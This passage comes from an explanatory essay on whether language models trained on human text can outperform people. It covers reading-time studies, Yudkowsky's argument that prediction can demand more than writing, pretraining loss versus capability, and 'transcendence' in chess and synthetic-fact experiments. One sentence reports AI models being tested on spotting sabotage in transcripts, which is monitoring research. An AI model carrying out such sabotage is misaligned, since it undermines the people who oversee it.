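If models and readers diverge because models have better access to earlier words, limiting that access should make models fit readers better. Several studies found that it does, whether researchers showed the model only the last few words or made it give more weight to recent ones. However, Oh and Linzen also cite a 2025 study by Thamma and Heilbron in which a fading memory helped models learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times.

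*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the conflict. The researchers gave GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context and compared its surprisal with reading times from four English datasets. The fit often had a small peak at two to four tokens, as the memory explanation predicts. But in the longer texts the fit then improved again, and it was best overall at 500 to 1,000 tokens.

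They then replaced every person or thing mentioned more than once with a pronoun, so that GPT-2 no longer had information about who or what the earlier text was about. This reduced the fit by roughly 20% to 40% at the longest contexts. In most of the longer texts, replacing things mentioned only once reduced the fit less. Readers evidently carry information across hundreds of words, so a model with a very short memory is also a poor model of a reader. Readers may, however, remember who is in a story without remembering how the author phrased it.

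### Do reading times reveal everything readers expect?

The argument assumes that people's eyes slow down in proportion to how unexpected a word is. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that reading times instead mostly reflect simple statistics about neighbouring words. An n-gram model captures these statistics by counting how often each word follows the one or few words before it.

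The argument is based on timing. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, while the brain response associated with retrieving a word's meaning occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The eyes therefore often have to start moving before the reader has fully understood the preceding words, so whatever guides them must be quick and shallow.

Michaelov and Levy tracked three families of models through training. The more closely a model's surprisal resembled an n-gram model's, the more closely it matched reading times. For Pythia, similarity to a bigram model, which uses pairs of adjacent words, had a correlation of 0.97 or higher with how well surprisal matched the time readers first spent on a word. But both measures change as training proceeds, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

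The Chinese data also contain a counterexample. During training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from n-gram statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that it lost at most 3% of its peak fit on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news.

If Michaelov and Levy are right, readers may predict more than their eye movements show, and the reversal is weaker evidence that models predict text better than they do. They also cite findings that more powerful models better predict other signs of language processing, including that slower brain response. The guessing games don't have this problem, because players could take as long as they liked.

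### Nested and misleading sentences

Oh and Linzen also point to sentences that are hard for people but easy for models. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt. Models give the verbs much higher probability than you would expect from people's reading times. Oh and Linzen think a Transformer may be able to look up several possible subjects at once without confusing them.

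A new experiment makes the memory explanation less convincing. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) timed 475 people reading sentences such as "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage". Readers spent 583 milliseconds on "leaves", compared with 490 when it came straight after "violinist". When the equally long phrase "in the large orchestra" separated the two words instead, they spent 512 milliseconds. Every type of model tested underestimated the extra time readers needed to link the verb to its subject. Perfect recall of earlier words can't be the reason for n-gram models, which see only a few words back. Adding a second nested clause also made readers slightly faster, which is hard to explain by an overloaded memory.

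Another test uses garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong interpretation. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", someone fed lamb to the girl, but most people assume that she was feeding a lamb until they reach "remained". In an earlier experiment described in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026), people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read that word and the next two than when the sentence had "who was" before "fed". GPT-2's surprisal over the same words rose by about 4 bits. Each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences, so the rise predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

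Timkey and colleagues tested whether the delay arises because people keep only one interpretation while models keep both. They used models that predict each word from explicit analyses of the sentence's grammar, which let them limit how many analyses a model could hold, from 1,000 down to one. Tighter limits mostly increased the predicted delay, but it stayed far below the human one, even when they removed the correct analysis altogether. They conclude that people probably need extra time to reinterpret the sentence. That time is spent recovering from a wrong prediction, so the length of the delay doesn't measure how much worse people are at predicting.

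*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can remove most of the mismatch. The researchers trained GPT-2 to match people's reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on new ones. Depending on the type of sentence, the smallest version predicted 7% to 19% of the human delay before this training and 73% to 83% after it. It also fitted ordinary reading better, but its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80. The model became more like a human reader as it became worse at predicting text, as Oh and Linzen would expect. But the training may just have taught the model to count the time people spend reinterpreting a sentence as surprisal. Yoshida and colleagues worry that if researchers are free to train a model however they like, no reading-time result could refute the theory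 that difficulty comes from surprisal.

### Memory and reasoning

Memory is most likely to explain the models' lead on names, facts and repeated wording. Without reasoning any better, a person with an encyclopedia could have supplied "Tupelo", and one allowed to turn back a few pages could have supplied "onions". None of these studies measures how much of the models' overall lead comes from such words, so better inference could account for part of it. But a lower perplexity than a human reader's is not in itself evidence of better reasoning, because knowing more and forgetting less would also lower it.

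## Does predicting human text well require more ability than its writers had?

Some text is hard to predict even with a perfect memory, because the writer knew something that a reader has to work out. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses such text to argue that predicting everything on the internet can take more intelligence than its smartest writer had, because predicting what someone writes may take more intelligence than writing it.

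### The writer multiplies, the predictor factors

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the next number reliably. If it divides by each prime in turn, it gets to 89 on the 24th try.

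Suppose that each number is a single token, and that earlier lines have shown the model that both primes have two digits and the smaller comes first. Its surprisal at "89" then depends on how much arithmetic it can do:

| What the model does | Probability it gives to 89 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes | 1/21 | 4.4 bits |
| Estimates that both primes must be large, and guesses among 83, 89 and 97 | 1/3 | 1.6 bits |
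| Factors 8633 | almost 1 | almost 0 bits |

Each improvement lowers the loss, including the last one, which the writer never needed. The difficulty comes from the order of the numbers. If the list gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply, as the writer did.

Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't be able to factor products of large primes. His example of hashes is harder still. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a page of hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict those texts.

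Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though the difference is smaller. Scientists write up their results after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. Journalists report events that nobody foresaw. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while a model predicts each token with a fixed amount of computation.

Predicting human text also requires predicting mistakes. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write that 52 − 17 = 45. A model has to apply this faulty rule to predict the pupil's homework, and the correct rule to predict the answer key. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays someone by guessing which errors they would make. She can guess correctly without being equally prone to error.

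### Brahe's records of Mars

The factoring example involves a method people already know. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different kind of example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but didn't discover the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's data to show that planets move in ellipses.

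An AI that has read only texts from 1601 or earlier, and has never heard of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, could be trained to predict each entry in his journal. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but about every 780 days it moves backwards for a while. An AI that could work out when this happens would predict the journal better, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped it work this out. This would happen even though Brahe couldn't have explained the pattern, because the position of Mars determined what he wrote.

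Cunningham calls the same mechanism "priors". A prior is an assumption about which patterns are likely, made before seeing the data. Suppose an instrument reads 5 on day 0, 1 on day 5, 5 on day 10 and 1 on day 15. Someone who expects each reading to be close to the last will predict 1 for day 20, while someone who expects cycles will predict 5 from the same data. If the cycle is real, only the second person will be right. A model whose priors fit the world better than those of the people who wrote its training text could therefore find a pattern in their records that none of them saw.

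Whether a user gets the prediction could depend on how they ask for it. Cunningham compares the prompts "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In the training text, people answer questions like the first from their own theories, so a good predictor should give the answer those theories imply. The second prompt begins a record of an observation, which depends on where Venus really is. A model that had found the true cycle should use it only for the second prompt. If asked whether the records contain an unknown pattern, it should say no, as a scientist of the time would.

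Cunningham knew of no clear real-world case in which a language model beat people because it had better priors. The closest evidence he cites comes from studies of simpler programs, going back to the 1950s. These studies found that linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of a few measurements, made better clinical judgements than experts did from the same few cues. A language model, though, has to find its patterns in text about everything rather than in a few measurements.

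### Does the trained model have the ability?

Critics in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay mostly accept that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. They object to his stronger claim, that the task is harder than being a human. One reviewer answers that the task of being a human isn't capped at human intelligence either, since more intelligent people are better at reaching their goals and predicting what will happen. Commenters in another thread compare predicting text almost perfectly with predicting what one's eyes will see well enough to get by. The first is harder, but only because the comparison sets a near-perfect standard for the model and an ordinary one for the person.

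A defender of the essay replied that Yudkowsky was describing the direction in which training pushes a model. Even when a model is as capable as a person, further improvement lowers its loss. Another commenter agreed and added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi.

On this reading Yudkowsky is right, and his argument refutes the claim that models must stop at human level because people wrote their training data. But it doesn't show how far any particular model will get. A task can always leave room for improvement, as calculating digits of pi does, without those who attempt it becoming good at it.

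A model may fail to learn an ability because it rarely needs it to predict the text. Suppose one token in a billion is the first factor in a list like Yudkowsky's. Learning to factor would save 4.4 bits on that token, which lowers the average loss by 4.4 billionths of a bit. Learning something about punctuation that saves a thousandth of a bit on every token would lower the average loss by over 200,000 times as much. A network has limited parameters and training, so it may never learn rare, difficult inferences that reduce the loss so little.

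The choice of training text also matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The ratio could be different for the largest models, since these models were small and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice.

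Some text can't be predicted at all. If a web page lists the results of fair coin tosses, every predictor loses at least one bit per toss on average, however intelligent it is. Most text is partly like this. In the tea example, even a model that knows exactly how often each word follows has a loss of 1.75 bits, and unless the context holds some further clue, no predictor can do better. In general,

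loss = entropy of the text + the cost of the model's errors

where the entropy is the loss of the best possible predictor.

A model can often predict well without finding the law that produced the data. If Anyone Builds It concedes that it is a separate question whether present architectures, training methods and data are good enough for AIs to surpass their teachers. It mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. But predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's laws. Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict where the planet will be next year. Newton's laws are needed for other questions, such as how strong the force on the planet is, or how the planet would move around a heavier star.

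These studies weaken the Brahe example. An AI that predicted his journal perfectly might have found Newton's laws, but it might also have found Kepler's ellipses, or only a set of repeating cycles. Any of these would make it better than Brahe at predicting Mars, but only Newton's laws would let it predict things that look nothing like the entries in his journal.

The website's answer dates from early 2025, and a later note adds that AIs have since done novel mathematical work and outperformed human mathematicians in some ways. But models now learn from much more than human text, so this success doesn't show that predicting people was enough. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out this broader training in 2024 and said that what pure text prediction could achieve was an academic question.

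### Why GPT-2 predicted better than people but wrote worse

Yudkowsky says that predicting a particular text is generally harder than producing a realistic one. Yet GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text and worse at writing it realistically. This is possible because neither GPT-2 nor the people were close to perfect at predicting, and tests of prediction and writing measure different things.

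A prediction score counts every token equally, including those that make no difference to the quality of the text. Suppose a person and a model both predict a 300-token page. On 290 tokens of ordinary phrasing, the model does better by half a bit per token because it knows better which words writers prefer. On the other ten, which depend on following the argument, it does worse by 8 bits per token. The model gains 145 bits and loses 80, so it scores better overall by 65 bits. But if it had to write the page, it would probably go wrong at those ten places, and a reader would notice those errors far more than its skill at choosing between "which" and "that" as people do.

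A writer can also choose any word and still produce human text, but a predictor has to anticipate which word the writer will choose. Yudkowsky imagines someone who makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". A predictor would have to model that person extraordinarily well to give "mongo" a probability of even 20%.

The list of prime products illustrates this. There are 231 different products of two two-digit primes, scattered between 121 and 9,409. Few people could say which numbers these are, so someone predicting the next product on the list might as well spread their probability evenly over the whole range, for a loss of about 13 bits per product. A model that has learned only the range predicts equally well. But if each has to add a line to the list, the person can multiply any two two-digit primes and always get a valid product, while the model draws a number from its probabilities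 and gets an invalid one about 39 times out of 40.

Small errors accumulate in longer texts. Suppose a model matches people's word choices exactly, except that it always gives 1% of its probability to words that make no sense in context. This adds only 0.014 bits per token to its loss. But a 500-token sample from the model will contain five senseless words on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. Each senseless word becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. A lower temperature makes such words rarer, but the model still has no plan for the rest of the page.

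A perfect predictor's probabilities would exactly match how often people continue each text in each way, so no test could distinguish its writing from theirs. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore compatible with GPT-2's poor essays. As models' prediction loss gets closer to the entropy of the text, the gap between how well they predict and how well they write should shrink.

### Loss and ability since GPT-3.5

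If there is no ceiling at human level, further reductions in loss should keep bringing new abilities even after models predict text better than people do. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are the best evidence on this so far. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the loss calculated with natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

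The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |

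GPT-3 was already far more accurate than people at guessing tokens on web pages, so all of these abilities appeared after models had passed human level at prediction. This is what we would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right. He also said, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and no tests for them exist yet.

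The small differences between the rows are hard to interpret because nobody knows the entropy of the text. If the entropy is 0.70, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes half of the model's remaining error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes about 7%. Yang reports that Pachocki acknowledges this and thinks small improvements near the limit could bring large gains in intelligence.

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

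One fairly ordinary explanation for this acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), it is common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If catching up explains the steep fall, it needn't continue at that rate. The commenter gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have considered this possibility.

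Others have questioned what the curve measures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and points out that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Loss and ability have often changed independently of each other, which is a bigger problem for the connection between them. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, gives figures for four of OpenAI's models, including a score that is an index of general capability.

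| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Yang, Pachocki thinks post-training only brings out abilities already latent in the base model. The table can't show whether this is true, because a low score could mean that the base model lacks an ability or that its post-training didn't bring it out.

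*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) predicts the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Together these two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

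Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The choice of text made little difference, which partly answers Ord's worry about code. But 19 models over 18 months are a small sample, and he isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

Ivanov also gives an extreme example of a model that could be arbitrarily capable and still predict text badly. The model never outputs the letter Z, so it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to something people do write.

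## How can a model trained to imitate many people outperform each of them?

A model that perfectly predicted the people who wrote its training text would reproduce both their mistakes and their insights. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying experts, normally expect the program to match those experts at best. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as replicating the expert's behaviour, not outperforming it.

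A language model has millions of authors, though, and copying many people at once is different from copying one. Cunningham lists five ways in which an imitator could do better than the people it imitates:

- Noise: people give varying answers to the same question, and a model that always gives the typical answer avoids much of the error in individual ones.
- Specialization: people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to each question will sound like a specialist in every field.
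- Interpolation: a model can combine what different people know, and so answer a question that none of them could.
- Priors: a model may make better assumptions than people do about which patterns are likely.
- Tacit knowledge: people can recognise good work that they can't explain or produce, and a model can learn from their judgments how to produce it.

A model can outperform each person it imitates by averaging out their errors (noise) or by following the right specialist on each topic (specialization). Neither mechanism requires knowledge beyond what some author already had, and these two have the clearest mathematics.

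### Why a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for the case in which a model trained on several experts' output scores higher on a test than the best of them. In symbols,

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is expert i, f̂ is the model trained on all the experts, and R is the average score over the test questions. This corresponds to Cunningham's strong standard, so the model doesn't have to beat the best person on each question.

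Zhang and colleagues start with an ideal case. The model has unlimited training data and copies it perfectly, and every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's probability for each answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities. If the program samples at temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

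Suppose three doctors make the right diagnosis 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. Sampling from a model that imitates them perfectly is like asking one of the three at random, so it gives the right diagnosis 60% of the time. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so the model can at best tie with the best doctor, and only if all three are equally good.

The proof depends on sampling at temperature 1 and on giving the experts equal weight. Lowering the temperature lets a model average out errors, and unequal weights let it choose the specialist.

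### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose that in some chess position 40% of the players in the training data find the right move, while the other 60% make one of six blunders, 10% each. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays the right move 40% of the time. As the temperature falls, it plays the right move more often, because that move is the most likely one. The table also shows what happens if all 60% make the same blunder.

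| Temperature | Right move, six different blunders | Right move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The likeliest move is the one that more players chose than any other, so always taking it amounts to holding a vote. The right move wins if it gets more votes than any single blunder, even without a majority. The model can therefore always be right in a position that most players got wrong, as long as their mistakes were scattered. But if those players all made the same mistake, the model always makes it too, and would have done better at temperature 1.

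Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence is possible at low temperatures exactly when a model that always picks the most likely answer beats the best expert. This can happen even with a single expert. A player who usually knows the right move but sometimes chooses one at random will rarely make any particular blunder, so a low-temperature model trained only on that player's games would outplay them.

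In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained only on a weaker model's answers similarly outperforms its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2 and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. The stronger model had already learned a great deal in pretraining, so averaging out the teacher's errors is probably only part of the explanation. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests on theoretical grounds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates the teacher's average prediction. It also suggests that concentrating the student's probabilities on fewer answers, as lowering the temperature does, can help.

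A vote can also overrule an expert who is much better than the rest. If one player in ten sees through a trap and the other nine don't, the group falls into it by nine votes to one. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found this limit in groups of AI models that deliberated together. Google's Gemini forecast more accurately alone than the group did. Anthropic's model had the best record at spotting sabotage in transcripts, but it did better than the group on only 12 of 25, and the difference could have been chance.

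### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained separate models, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

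| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

The first two models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time, up from 23%.

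This is what you would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. A player who avoids serious blunders on 95% of moves will get through only about one 38-move game in seven without one. A model that always plays the move these players would choose most often might avoid nearly all of those blunders. Its games would then be better than the ones the players usually manage, even though they often choose the same moves.

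### Why the third model gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 have more mistakes in common than players rated 1000 do, and a vote removes fewer of them.

To check this, the researchers measured how varied the moves in each dataset were. They sampled a million games from each and took the positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, divided by its highest possible value:

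−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y, and n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. In the earlier example, with 30 legal moves, it is 0.51 for six different blunders and 0.20 for one shared blunder. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for players rated up to 1300 and lowest for players rated up to 1500, as the explanation predicts.

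This supports the explanation only weakly. Most positions after about move 16 occur just once, so the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where many blunders happen. It also counts variety among good moves, so if half the players open with the king's pawn and half with the queen's pawn, the entropy is high but there are no errors to remove. Both successful models stopped near 1500, which may simply be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

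A larger model trained on stronger players doesn't seem to have surpassed them either. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, then continued on games by players rated at least 2200. The model always plays its most likely move, and it reached 1890 on a Stockfish-based scale that isn't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Badanin also trained 14 copies to imitate individual top players but describes the 1890-rated model as stronger than any of them, so imitating some of the best players in the world didn't bring a model close to their level.

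Players of that strength calculate many moves ahead, while the model picks a move without any search, so it can learn which moves they tend to choose but can't work out why. The proofs about transcendence assume a perfect imitator, but real models add errors of their own. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), training would lead language models to make errors even if the training text contained none.

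A vote can only select a move that some players already make. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their result as a sign of superintelligence. They write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not, and that they have not shown that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning.

### Low temperature in language models

We can learn more about what this could mean for a chatbot from facts than from chess. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". The names were fictional, so GPT-2 could not have learned these facts in pretraining.

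The researchers then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts. For each fact an expert didn't know, the expert believed a false version that replaced one of the names with another entity of the same kind. They trained GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs stating these experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

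On average, 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact. If there are 200 places where Glimmerhold could have died, the other 80 experts spread their votes so thinly that most wrong places get one vote or none. With only a few experts, a wrong answer can easily tie with the right one or win by chance.

Lower temperatures also improve real language models' answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. It solved 49.6% at temperature 1 and 69.0% at a low temperature.

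However, a low temperature applies to each token separately, so it only approximates a vote on whole answers. Suppose the right move in the earlier example is a rook move and all six blunders are queen moves. Chess notation begins with the piece, R or Q, so a model that writes one character at a time first has to choose between R at 40% and Q at 60%. At a very low temperature it always writes Q and therefore blunders, even though the rook move was four times as common as any other complete move.

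Karan and Du avoid this by applying the sharpening to whole answers. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onwards and tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the model. This takes about nine times as many tokens but raised accuracy to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the same model reached after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such methods work best when the base model already favours the right answers. Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, a weaker model, solved 43.6% of the same problems with a method that sharpened its probabilities more accurately, and 46.6% with a less accurate method. Choosing a model's most likely answer more consistently doesn't help if that answer is wrong. These experiments compare each model with itself, so they don't show that it outperformed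 the people who wrote its training text.

### When the mistakes agree

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares scattered errors with shared ones. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

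The largest models in this experiment had 86 million parameters. When they always took the most likely token, they solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on the consistent rule. In a related test, Krestnikov varied how common the false rule was. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

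Part of the advantage with random errors arises because they spread probability across many different wrong answers. Krestnikov therefore also compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong answer the random errors could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the total. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 59% with random errors and 49% with the consistent rule. Training seems to have made the models modestly favor correct answers over random errors, but not over consistent ones. These models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown.

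### Choosing the specialist

Many human misconceptions are more like a consistent rule than random errors. If most people who have never studied bats think that bats are blind, a vote among everyone will get the answer wrong. But if zoologists write most of the text about bats, a model that predicts this text will mostly reproduce what zoologists write. Cunningham's example is that language models answer questions about fish like an ichthyologist and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian.

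Here the experts no longer have equal weight, so the proof that a perfect imitator can't win at temperature 1 doesn't apply. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two experts, a and b, can beat both of them in this way only if

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₓ(fₐ) is expert a's expected score on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a is the one who wrote about x, and E is the average over the test. In other words, the better expert on a question must, on the whole, write more about it than the others do.

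Suppose a hydrologist answers 90% of questions about lakes correctly and 30% of questions about beetles, and for an entomologist it is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. The model's score depends on who writes about what:

| Share of the text on each subject by its specialist | Value of the expression | Model's score at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% |
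| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |

A positive value doesn't guarantee transcendence. The expression equals twice the margin by which the model beats the experts' average, so the better expert can still outscore the model. If the hydrologist knew 80% of the beetle answers and the entomologist 85%, and each specialist wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the value would be 0.195. But the model would score 81% overall and the hydrologist 85%.

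The theorem also doesn't cover low temperatures, where a model can sometimes find the specialist's answer without unequal weights. Suppose ten experts write equally often about a question with 20 possible answers. One of them, the specialist, knows the answer, and the other nine guess at random. The right answer then gets 14.5% of the probability and each wrong one 4.5%, so a low-temperature model gives the right answer every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The result depends on the non-specialists guessing at random, and it would fail if they shared a misconception.

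In their second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts of their invented world into 5,000 subjects and gave the experts different specialities. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to their subjects, so that an expert who had a share s of a subject right wrote down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts never write about subjects they know nothing about. At α = 0.8, they write about 20% of the facts they come across in such a subject, and everything they write about it is false. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

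The number of experts matters because at least one of them has to know each fact. If 100 experts each know a random 1% of the facts, more than a third of the facts are unknown to all of them. With 500 experts, that share falls below 1%.

The experiment is a less convincing test of shared misconceptions. Its false facts again appear to have been random replacements, so averaging out errors may have contributed to the result when α was below 1. A harder test would give all the non-specialists the same false belief.

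### When the ill-informed write the most

Choosing the specialist fails on topics where the people who know least write most of the text. Cunningham's suggested examples are conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. Believers in astrology probably write most of the text about what Virgos are like, so a good predictor of that text should answer like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about Virgos in October 2023, it listed their supposed traits as facts. Lowering the temperature can't correct this, because it favors the most common answer, which would still be the astrologers' answer.

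Experts can cause the same problem by writing about subjects they don't know. In Cunningham's mathematical model, two people each know the answers to different questions. If both write only about what they have observed, the computer learns from both and outperforms them. If both also write guesses about everything else, he conjectures that the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

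Choosing the specialist perfectly only matches the best person in each field, but that is enough to beat every individual on a broad test. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. To beat the specialists in their own fields, a model must do something more, such as combine their knowledge, which the third experiment studied.

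### Learning from people's judgments

A model can also outperform specialists by drawing on people's tacit knowledge. Many people can tell a good joke from a bad one without being able to write a good one or explain the difference. Cunningham compares this to memory, where people are better at recognising a word they have seen than at recalling it.

Suppose a reader unknowingly scores summaries by giving 2 points for stating the outcome and 1 for naming the people involved, and subtracting 3 for quoting the original. The reader believes quotations add a point, so they include all three when writing a summary, which scores 0. But when comparing other people's summaries, they reliably prefer those without quotations. A model that learns the real scoring rule from these choices can try every combination and write a summary that scores 3.

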